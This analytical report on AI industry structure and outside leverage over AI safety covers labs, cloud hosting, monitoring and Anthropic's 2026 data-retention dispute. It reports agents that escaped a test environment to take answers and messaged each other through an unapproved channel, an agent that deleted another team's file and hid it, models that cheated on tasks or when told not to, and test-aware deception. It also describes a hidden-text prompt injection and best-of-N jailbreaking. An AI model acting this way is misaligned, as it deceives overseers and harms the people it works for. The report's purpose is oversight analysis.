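In the first half of 2026, investors worried that AI would replace traditional business software. SAP's shares fell below €130 in July. By late October they had risen more than 50% from that low, according to trend.at's *SAP wächst stark im Cloudbestand und wird optimistischer* (2026), and they rose again after SAP reported that its backlog of cloud contracts had grown 28%.

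The recovery didn't extend to every company. TMTPost's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌* reports that ServiceNow's shares fell by more than 24% on 29 October and pulled down others, including Workday (over 6%) and Salesforce (over 4%). On 2 December, Salesforce's shares fell by more than 10% after it reported results.

ServiceNow and Salesforce had both just beaten analysts' revenue forecasts, but investors were reacting to signs of slower growth ahead. They watch the value of signed contracts that a company expects to turn into revenue over the next 12 months. ServiceNow expects growth in this value to slow from 20.5% to 18.5% in one quarter. Salesforce expects 9% growth, below the 11% analysts had hoped for.

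If agents were replacing business software, this measure would probably show it before revenue did, because a customer with a three-year contract keeps paying for all its seats until renewal, even if few people still log in. Growth of 9% or 18.5% isn't a collapse, but it will take another year or two of renewals to know whether customers are cutting seats.

Factors other than AI may also explain these results. ServiceNow's profit fell about 45%, and 24/7 Wall St. reports that acquisition costs cut its operating margin from 17% to 9.5%, which would explain most of the drop. Some of Salesforce's 13% growth may come from companies it has bought. Salesforce also says it has persuaded customers to sign longer contracts, which could mean that customers are happy with the product or that Salesforce wants to commit them before agents improve.

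The big vendors' earnings so far are better evidence of AI's effect on them than their share prices, which mostly reflect guesses about the 2030s. The earnings suggest that AI has not yet taken much revenue from these vendors, but there is little sign that it has added much either, except perhaps at Microsoft.

### The weak spots on each side

More than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in a year, but many of its contracts let a customer cut its usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, slightly less than the company's revenue for that quarter. As of October 2025, Salesforce's customers had committed to $59.5 billion, nearly six quarters of its revenue.

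Anthropic is trying to change this by offering cheaper tokens to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum. This makes its revenue more secure but lowers its margin, at least on those customers. Loose contracts don't seem to have hurt Anthropic so far, since its customers could leave but have mostly bought more.

Labs also need access to the customer's records, and vendors control the systems that hold them. A lab's agent would still be worth using if the vendor charged a few cents per action, but it might not be if a rule like SAP's made it slower and more expensive than the vendor's own agent.

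The vendors' main weakness is that their suppliers now compete with them. A lab could raise its prices, or keep its best model for its own products for a few months. Millward (2026) reported in July, in *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*, that Nadella insists models are just "an input". Microsoft can say this more easily than Salesforce or ServiceNow because it has its own models and a licence to OpenAI's. The vendors are protected because several labs make good models and want their business, but they would lose that protection if one lab pulled well ahead.

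A vendor that sells an assistant for a flat monthly fee can also lose money on its heaviest users, because it pays the lab for each token they use. This gives vendors a strong reason to add usage charges, use cheaper models where they can, or train their own.

### Start-ups built on AI

Some of the strongest products come from start-ups that buy models from the labs and compete on how well they understand one job. Wang and colleagues found that large companies value start-ups for their faster innovation, deeper focus on AI and greater flexibility. A start-up can also choose the best model for each task, whereas a lab has an incentive to use its own.

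For most uses of AI, the large companies surveyed were shifting from building their own tools on top of a model to buying finished applications. This seems to help anyone who sells applications, including Microsoft, but it weakens the theory that labs will replace everything between the model and the user.

A senior ServiceNow executive said in November that competition from smaller software companies was increasing, according to *ServiceNow Targets Back-Office AI Growth as EmployeeWorks Hits $100 Million* (Lincoln, 2026).

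Salesforce is buying some of its competitors. In 2026 it completed its purchase of Fin for $3.6 billion and agreed to buy Cresta for $2.7 billion. Both are customer-service start-ups. The $6.3 billion total is more than one and a half times the annual revenue Salesforce last reported from Agentforce and Data 360. Salesforce would probably not spend this much if Agentforce were already winning this market comfortably.

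The acquired start-ups built products that a much larger company couldn't easily match, so their owners captured a lot of value. But the established vendor ends up with the customer relationships, which is one reason incumbents may look stronger in later surveys than the products they built themselves would justify.

Start-ups share the weaknesses of both vendors and labs. They depend on labs for models, and some labs sell competing products, for example in coding. They also depend on vendors for access to data, so rules like SAP's affect them at least as much as they affect Anthropic, which can offer a vendor a partnership in return. Most start-ups are private and publish few financial accounts, so their market share is harder to estimate than that of the other two groups.

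### Who is ahead in each kind of product

The labs probably lead in coding. Anthropic's models were the most popular choice for software development in a16z's survey, and its revenue has multiplied since. Coding also suits outside agents, which can usually work on a copy of the files and run tests to check their work without a vendor's permission. GitHub Copilot was still the most widely used coding product at large companies in January, and the credits its users spend on agent features more than doubled in the quarter to September. But Copilot can have more customers even if the labs earn more revenue, especially where it runs on their models. Start-ups such as Cursor are also serious competitors.

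Microsoft leads in office work. It has the customer relationships and the employees' documents, and it usually decides which model answers. No lab has matched that combination inside large companies. But Microsoft's lead over ChatGPT in workplace chat was shrinking at the start of the year, and the growth in Copilot's daily users since then doesn't show whether ChatGPT has kept closing the gap. Google may be just as strong among companies that use Gmail and Google Docs, but less of the evidence covers them.

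Customer service is the most open of the four. OpenAI's models were the most popular for it in a16z's survey, but whoever sells the application seems to keep most of the money, because inference costs little compared with the employee time it saves. The best evidence on quality is that Salesforce paid billions for two start-ups. Salesforce now has a good chance of leading, mostly through acquisitions, and its main competition may come from new start-ups.

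The established vendors are safest in systems of record, the software that holds a company's official accounts, orders or staff records. JPMorganChase, for example, is moving its main corporate ledger to SAP's latest software. Accountants need a payment to go through the same way every time, which fixed rules do well and language models still can't guarantee. Vendors could lose ground here mainly by overcharging for access, which would give customers a reason to move their records despite the delay and expense. SAP's prices for 2027 will be an early test of this risk.

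## What gives an outsider influence over AI safety

Different companies lead in different kinds of product, so no single company decides how safely businesses use AI. An outsider who wants to make that use safer has to choose which companies to press, and the company with the most revenue may be a poor choice.

Leverage here means an outsider's ability to change how companies build or use AI by putting pressure on a particular firm. A regulator, auditor, safety researcher or large customer might do this through a legal order, a contract term or an embarrassing test result.

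### Five tests

Whether a firm is worth pressing depends on five questions.

- Power: can the firm change the thing that matters? Anthropic can retrain Claude. The British bank can't, but it can keep Claude out of its payment system.
- Sight: can the firm see the problem? AWS runs Claude on Bedrock, where Anthropic usually can't see a customer misusing it.
- Motive: does law or self-interest push the firm to act? Firms tend to act faster when they bear the cost of the harm themselves.
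- Number: are there few enough such firms to oversee? A regulator can get to know five labs well, but not every business that uses Copilot.
- Exit: can users easily go elsewhere? If they can, a safeguard at one firm may only move the harmful use to another.

A firm that fails one test badly may give outsiders little leverage even if it does well on the other four.

Exit matters most when the user is the one trying to cause harm. A rough formula is:

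Harmful requests stopped = share the firms receive × share their safeguards block × share of blocked users who give up

Here are three situations with invented numbers:

| Who adds the safeguard | Requests they receive | Share blocked | Blocked users who give up | Harmful requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | 50% | 90% | 40% | 18% |
| Three labs | 90% | 90% | 80% | 65% |
| Three labs, but users can get an equally good open-weight model | 90% | 90% | 40% | 32% |

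Adding the other two labs less than doubles the number of requests covered but more than triples the number stopped, because blocked users have fewer alternatives. An outsider may therefore gain more from a modest rule that binds every lab than from an excellent agreement with one. Users switching providers is much less of a problem when they want the safeguard, as the bank does when protecting its own data.

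### Which firms can do which safety tasks

| Task | Frontier lab | Cloud provider | Software vendor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Trains the model and tests it first | Can test models before selling them | Can test models inside its product | Can test the product on its own cases |
| Securing weights | Guards its own copies | Guards the copies it hosts | Usually holds none | Usually holds none |
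| Model safeguards | Trains refusals and can filter requests it handles | Can filter requests it handles | Writes the instructions and checks answers | Writes instructions for assistants it builds |
| Misuse monitoring | Sees requests when it runs the model | Sees requests when it runs the model | Sees how customers use its product | Sees what its own staff do |
| Agent permissions | Sets defaults in its own agents | Supplies access controls | Decides what agents can do in its software | Decides which data and actions to allow |
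| Withdrawal | Can retire a model or cut off a customer | Can stop hosting or selling a model | Can switch to another model | Can stop using the product |

Only the first task belongs mainly to the labs. Monitoring depends on who runs the model, which came into dispute in 2026. The law gives duties to only some of these firms.

Google fills the first three columns when Gemini drafts an email in Gmail, so an outsider who persuades Google can change nearly everything at once. To get the same result for Claude in Copilot, the outsider would have to persuade both Anthropic and Microsoft.

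### Four cases

#### Stolen weights

Thieves who copy the weights of a frontier model can run it with no monitoring and train away its refusals. Only the companies that hold copies of the weights can prevent the theft. For Claude, these include AWS, because Bedrock runs on copies in AWS's own accounts. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models covers their weights.

Each additional holder of a model's weights gives thieves another target. If three holders each had an independent 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 6%.

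Companies that hold model weights have a strong motive to protect them, because a theft could give a rival something that cost billions of dollars to make. But if the thieves planned an attack, the public would lose more than the companies, so self-interest alone probably produces too little security. Outsiders have only a few companies to oversee, and their influence doesn't depend on whether customers can switch providers. After a theft, almost nobody has leverage, because the weights can't be recalled, as happened to Meta when Llama's weights were posted on 4chan.

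#### A request for help with a biological weapon

A lab can train its model to refuse such requests and filter the ones it fails to refuse. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security start-up, estimates how often a single attack attempt gets past these defences. For biological weapons, the figure is 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

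An attacker can try repeatedly, so those rates are less reassuring than they look. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 44% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 72% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. A company that monitors its traffic could close the account well before the twentieth attempt, so refusals and monitoring work better together. A successful attempt also doesn't mean the attacker has a weapon, since the model's help could be wrong or incomplete.

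Outsiders have less influence over safety when attackers can switch to another model. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and a determined attacker will look for the weakest model. Software vendors and deployers can do very little about this, because the attacker doesn't need their products, such as office assistants.

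Some of the best places to intervene may be outside the AI supply chain. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the best way to address biological risks from AI is to screen attempts to obtain what is needed for a weapon. A company that makes DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences whichever model the buyer used, so switching models doesn't help an attacker avoid the check.

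#### An office agent that obeys a hidden instruction

A fraudster sends the British bank a complaint that contains an instruction in white text on a white background, directing any AI that reads the email to send the customer's records to an outside address. The bank's agent has to read the email to do its job. Because a model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, the agent may follow the fraudster's instruction as though it came from the bank. This attack is called indirect prompt injection.

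The lab can train the model to ignore such lines, but not perfectly. In a month-long contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK's AI Security Institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to do something harmful, and 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded.

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 booby-trapped emails and its agent obeys 3.4% of them. That makes 34 leaks. If the agent has to ask an employee before it sends anything outside the bank, and employees catch nine out of ten bad requests, about three leaks remain. The lab would have to make its model ten times more resistant to get the same result through training alone. (Models have changed since 2025, and the contest covered many kinds of attack, so the 3.4% is only illustrative.)

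The bank, as a deployer, has the strongest motive, but there are far too many deployers for an outsider to pressure one at a time. The vendor is probably the best target because it can make the approval step the default for all its customers.

#### A model that behaves well only when someone is testing it

Suppose a model recognises when it is being tested and follows the rules, then breaks them in ordinary work. The bank's and the vendor's trials of the product would both go well. An outside auditor who tested the model through an API could also wrongly conclude that it follows the rules.

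The lab has the best chance of finding and fixing deception in its model, because it has the training records and can examine the model's internal workings. Narayanan and Kapoor list the ability to examine those workings among the advantages that make deception an engineering problem, though an important one. But this requires access to the weights, so a regulator needs the lab's cooperation to do it. Even a lab with a strong incentive to look for deception can still miss it.

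Vendors and deployers can limit the damage through tight permissions. They may also be the first to notice something odd in real use, and then the lab finds out only if they report it.

### The argument that makers matter most

The argument for concentrating on labs runs as follows:

1. The gravest risks come from what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and training shapes both.
2. Some of the harm can happen before the lab sells the model, through theft, an accident in testing or the lab's own use.
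3. Customers and vendors can do nothing at that stage.
4. So outsiders who care most about the gravest risks should press the labs first.

An incident in July 2026 supports the second and third premises. OpenAI was testing models' hacking ability without some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Forgepoint Capital's *Reward Hacking and the Limits of Targeted Detection* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model found a way onto the internet and tried to take the test's answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test should have kept the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages through a bulletin board that OpenAI hadn't approved. Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement.

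No vendor's permission system or bank's approval step could have prevented this. But OpenAI was using its own models, and it chose the test environment and removed some of the safeguards. A better-sealed environment might have contained the same models. The incident is therefore a good reason to press labs on how they test models as well as how they train them.

A second objection is that nobody has yet suffered a catastrophe of the kind the first premise describes, so the argument relies partly on forecasts. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Companies rarely volunteer problems with their main product, which makes the statement more credible. However, a lab worried about its rivals could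 also benefit from a slowdown that applied to everyone.

Competition also weakens a lab's motive to act on safety, because a lab that delays a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. This is more a reason for outsiders to press all the labs at once than a reason not to press them. Each lab risks less by acting first if its competitors are under the same pressure.

### The argument that the place of use matters most

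Narayanan and Kapoor first made the opposite case in March 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, a post in their newsletter. Their later essay develops it, and for misuse the argument is roughly this:

1. Whether a capability is harmful depends on the context.
2. The model often lacks that context.
3. Giving the model much more information about its users would create new risks, such as leaks of personal data.
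4. So safeguards in the model will either block legitimate uses or miss attackers who disguise what they are doing.
5. The main defences should therefore be downstream, where attackers use the model's output.

In phishing, an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password. A persuasive email to an employee of a large company could be marketing or the start of a fraud. The attacker's software combines the steps, so the plan may never appear in the model's input. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

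These defences are downstream of the model, but the deployer often doesn't own them. The bank can train its staff, but companies that run email services and make browsers can protect many more people. Microsoft and Google run email services and make browsers, so outsiders have a reason to press these large incumbents apart from their role in selling AI.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system or the place of use, so blanket rules don't help. For example, a request for step-by-step help with making a pathogen more dangerous is suspicious even without context, and very few people would lose anything if the model refused, whereas refusing to write persuasive emails would inconvenience millions.

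Narayanan and Kapoor accept that model safeguards reduce harmful or biased outputs and slow casual attackers, so their disagreement with O'Keefe is partly about how much weight to give these safeguards and may be narrower than the two titles suggest.

They extend the argument from misuse to misaligned models, which act against the intentions of their developers or users. They expect organisations to give AI consequential work only after it has performed reliably in less critical jobs, so a system that took instructions dangerously literally would fail in those jobs first. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero.

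The weakest part of the case in *AI as Normal Technology* is its reliance on early trials to reveal faults. A model that behaves well only when it is being tested could pass every one. The paper also emphasises slow adoption and institutional limits. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this emphasis understates AI's impact, even though *AI as Normal Technology* denies doing so. If organisations hand over important work to AI faster than *AI as Normal Technology* expects, fewer faults will show up in time.

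Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position for a period of faster progress. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They favour many kinds of defence, including alignment, and say that society's resilience is the most neglected. If they are right about availability, safeguards at a few labs won't be enough, but pressure on those labs could still be useful.

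### How much the model and the setting each matter

Recent experiments have varied either the model or the way people use it. Both make a large difference.

#### The same tasks with different models

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task. It gave agents built on 20 models the same 25 scenarios, set in 11 environments, and ran each version five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

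| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the test can't reliably rank models with similar scores. But sampling error doesn't explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

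A lab's name doesn't reliably predict how often its models cheat, as Google's models are near both ends of the table. The vendor of a product that switches models automatically, such as Copilot, could therefore change how often its agents cheat without changing anything the customer sees. The variation within a lab also means that labs can probably reduce cheating when they try. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, although the newer model may differ in many other ways.

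Models rank differently on different risks. Google's newest models were among the strongest against hidden instructions, according to Faisal, while attackers succeeded against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL within 15 attempts in 94.3% of cases. A customer who chose a model by its cheating score could pick the wrong one for reading outside email.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured cheating differently, using an automated monitor that read the full record of what each model thought and did and flagged any action that the rules prohibited or that went outside the task's scope. The monitor can miss cases, so UK AISI treats its results as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol would raise concerns about a prohibited action and then carry it out anyway. These were cybersecurity tests, so a low score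 on Gray Swan's everyday tasks may not carry over to hacking.

#### The same model with different instructions

The security firm Dreadnode tested whether users could stop models from cheating by telling them not to. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes 1,518 runs, in which 22 models each attempted 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the harshest, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

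A deployer can therefore prevent about three-quarters of the cheating with a paragraph of instructions, at least on average in these tests. But four models cheated more when told not to, and eight still passed some tasks by cheating under the harshest instructions. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure, so a deployer that checked only for web searches would have overestimated its success.

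#### The same model working alone or in a team

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) kept the model the same and changed how agents worked together. In one experiment, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

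The experiment tested which goal the agents would sacrifice when they couldn't both catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of at least $1,445. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14 people and missing at least half of the sepsis cases.

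Teams of agents missed more sepsis cases than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 1 to 5 points for the two weakest models.

The researchers then tried various ways to close the gap. The table gives average results across the five models, compared with the basic team.

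| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share of the gain that testing, finding and fixing problems accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coding agent responsible for keeping the whole system safe, with permission to change any file. The safety document was a specification the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

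To find out why, the researchers had another model read every transcript and record whether any agent had tested the finished system, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did each of these less often. Once the researchers controlled for these behaviours, the single agent's advantage over the basic team shrank from 24 points to 4. This fits a diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and leaves the overall result to others. The evidence isn't conclusive, because teams that run more tests may be more careful in other ways.

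The pattern was weaker in the other tasks. When the task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other models, and diffusion of responsibility explained it less clearly. On ten consulting assignments, some ethically dubious, teams did clearly worse with Claude Opus 4.1 but less so with most of the other models. The study covers only Anthropic's models, and an Anthropic fellowship programme supported it.

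An outsider who tests a model alone can miss most of the danger, as the sepsis result shows. A safety test of Mythos Preview as a single agent would not have revealed the 59-point drop. Whoever writes the harness, usually the vendor or the deployer, can appoint a safety lead without retraining any model. Labs could also build one into the agent software they supply.

Cheating can spread among AI agents that work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too, including agents that rarely cheated alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A deployer might therefore do better to delete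 rejected work from the shared record than to leave it there with a warning label.

### The argument that a few dominant firms are easier to oversee

The case for preferring a concentrated market has three premises:

1. Overseers have limited staff and expertise.
2. When a few firms handle most of the deployment, overseers can study each one closely, and a single change reaches most users.
3. Large firms can afford safety work and have valuable reputations to lose.

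An inspectorate with 60 staff could assign 20 people to each of three firms, or one person to each of 60 firms. One person probably couldn't even read all the documentation a frontier lab produces.

Dominant firms may also gain power over their overseers. An evaluator that earns its living by testing models for 60 firms of equal size loses less than 2% of its work if one of them drops it over a critical report. If there are only three such firms, it loses a third.

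Evaluators depend on labs for access as well as money. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, can't address the threat of losing future access. He illustrates this with an invented evaluator who worries that he will lose both a job offer and his next invitation if he writes a harsh report. He also says the standard doesn't cover evaluators' recent employment at AI companies.

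Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* shows how much a non-profit evaluator can depend on donations from lab employees. Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. It took no money from the labs themselves and had done no paid evaluations. An organisation that gets 38% of its income from people at two labs has a reason to stay on good terms with them, though the donations aren't evidence of bias and Transluce deserves credit for publishing the numbers.

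Gray Swan funds its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks, though Nvidia has not ranked well in its tests so far.

Regulators with a legal right to inspect don't need a company's permission, so market concentration threatens their influence less than that of private evaluators. They still need staff who understand the technology, and many of those people will have worked at a lab or hope to. Funding private evaluators from a common pool would help them financially but wouldn't secure them access.

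Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly that concentrating advanced AI in a few closely watched hands makes sense if the main danger is an uncontrollable superintelligence, but makes things worse if the main danger is people and companies using AI to exploit others. They don't think compromise between the two positions works, because a measure that helps against one danger can aggravate the other. They favour more transparency, which helps in both cases.

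Concentration also means that agents share faults. If 80% of office agents ran on one lab's model, a hidden instruction that fooled that model would threaten all of those agents. The lab could also correct them all at once, so whether concentration is better than a fragmented market depends on how quickly the lab finds and fixes the fault.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

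Until a developer releases an open-weight model, it has as much power over that model as any other lab has over its own. It can train the model differently, test it for dangerous abilities or decide not to publish it. After release, it has no control over the copies, so an outsider's leverage over the developer mostly ends for that model.

The four open-weight models Gray Swan tested cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Those from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Openness itself doesn't cause cheating, since two closed models had the worst scores, but it makes cheating harder to fix. Google can replace Gemini 3.8 Flash for everyone who uses it through Google's services, whereas copies of an open-weight model will keep cheating until each user replaces them.

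When a lab releases a model's weights, leverage over safety moves to whoever runs the copies. A host such as Fireworks AI, which rents out open-weight models by the request, can filter requests and close accounts much as a lab can. A bank that runs its own copy has full control over it and good reason to be careful. But pressuring hosts won't stop an attacker who has enough hardware to run the model privately.

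Open weights also make some oversight easier. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings and test it without asking permission, so the developer can't punish a critical evaluator by withholding access to that model. Narayanan and Kapoor support open models partly because they keep power from concentrating, but acknowledge that this policy could be dangerous if superintelligence proved uncontrollable.

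A good open-weight model also weakens an outsider's leverage over closed labs, because users whom those labs refuse can switch to it. In the invented example earlier, an open model halved the number of harmful requests that three labs could stop. The effect depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. If the gap were six months, safeguards on a newly dangerous ability would work well for about six months, giving DNA suppliers, email services and other downstream defenders that long to prepare.

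## Who watches for misuse when clouds sell the models

Refusals alone won't stop a patient attacker, so somebody also has to monitor each account's activity. Anthropic can do this when it runs Claude itself. When AWS runs Claude on Bedrock, AWS handles the traffic, and it had promised customers that their text would never reach Anthropic. In June 2026 Anthropic tried to change that, and its customers objected.

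### One request or many

The simplest monitoring uses classifiers, programs that read a request or an answer and estimate what harm it might involve. A classifier works while the model is answering, so nobody has to store the text. On Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safeguards can block questions about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

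Some attacks look harmless when each request is viewed alone. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* relays an example in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. The British bank's own security team might ask any of these questions.

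Other attacks rely on repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of slight variations of a prompt to see whether any gets through. A classifier that checks each request separately would not flag the one that succeeded, but anyone who could review the hundreds of failed attempts would recognise the attack immediately.

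Stolen logins are harder to spot because the requests come from a real customer's account, and only a change in how the account is used reveals the theft. Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Reviewing many requests together can also catch an agent that misbehaves unprompted, for example by continuing after its user tells it to stop.

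All of this requires someone to keep the text, or at least a record derived from it, long enough to compare requests, which conflicts with zero data retention.

### What the lab couldn't see

An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes how Bedrock worked before June. Classifiers checked the traffic automatically, AWS stored no prompts or answers, and no AWS employee read them. Labs could receive only anonymised statistics from the classifiers. Anthropic might have learned that hacking requests were rising on Bedrock, but not which customer sent them or what they said.

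AWS could use the classifiers' scores to spot accounts that repeatedly caused trouble. But without the text, it couldn't later work out whether a series of mildly suspicious requests added up to an attack.

Selling through several clouds makes the problem worse. An attacker with accounts on AWS and Google Cloud leaves some evidence with each, and neither provider can see what the other has. The lab is the only company that does business with both, so it is the natural one to combine the evidence, but the privacy promise keeps the lab from seeing it.

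Customers still valued the promise. Regulated companies used it to get their lawyers and security reviewers to approve Bedrock. Securosis, a cloud-security research firm, argued that AWS's real product was Bedrock's neutrality between customers and labs.

### The dispute

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with a requirement that every prompt and answer be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. The requirement overrode existing zero-retention agreements, but older Claude models kept their old terms. According to Channel Insider, Anthropic wrote in a risk report that the rule would be "unpopular" with customers used to zero retention.

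The condition went further on Bedrock, where customers could use the models only if they switched on a setting that let AWS keep their text and share it with Anthropic. AWS said that Anthropic also required human review. AWS said the data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic said on its support page that data from Bedrock stayed inside AWS. Securosis suggested both statements could be true if Anthropic's reviewers were reading text held in AWS's storage.

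InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* collected the objections:

- A German user called the rule a "deal breaker" and expected many European companies to agree.
- A healthcare user had a contract with AWS that covered patient data, but none with Anthropic, and so couldn't legally send it any.
- Anthropic is an American company, so US authorities might be able to demand the stored text.

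Some of the anger was about the launch itself. According to Securosis, AWS gave customers' security teams no warning, and anyone with the right key could turn on sharing for a whole account with one command. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the new models (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). The argument continued even though a US government directive took both models off Bedrock on 12 June.

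OpenAI saw a competitive opportunity and, on 19 August, previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across many requests while keeping the company's zero-retention promise. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two companies' policies, as many purchasing departments presumably did too.

On 1 September, 84 days after the original rule, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the monitoring data in storage that the customer controls. The system wasn't ready, so Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 in the meantime. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that the customer-controlled storage became available on 23 November. The storage is still in public beta.

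AWS had changed its own arrangement by then. In mid-June, its documentation still required sharing with the lab. By the time AWS launched Fable 5.1, around 1 September, its own staff did the reviewing and the lab received nothing.

### The rules in December 2026

Anthropic calls its strongest models "covered models" and added Fable 5.2 to the list on 9 November. The 30-day rule is still the default for all of them, but the company that keeps the text varies.

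| How the bank gets Fable 5.2 | Who keeps the text | Who may read flagged text | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS staff | In beta, run by AWS |
| Google Cloud | Google | Unclear | In beta, run by Google |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers | In beta, run by Anthropic |
| Direct from Anthropic | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers | In beta, run by Anthropic |
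| Microsoft Foundry | Probably Anthropic, which runs the model | Probably Anthropic reviewers | Not yet available |

The European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic on Bedrock for up to 30 days, checks it automatically, may have its own staff read what the classifiers flag, and doesn't share any of it with the lab. The same rule applies outside Europe. AWS's general documentation, which also covers Fable 5.2, says that AWS doesn't currently share customers' content with any lab. The sharing setting from June still exists, but AWS now labels it "legacy" and treats customers who left it on the same as everyone else.

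The European edition limits human review to flagged traffic, while the general edition says AWS may review any request to these models. Only the European edition gives an end date for the temporary zero-retention offer, 31 December 2026.

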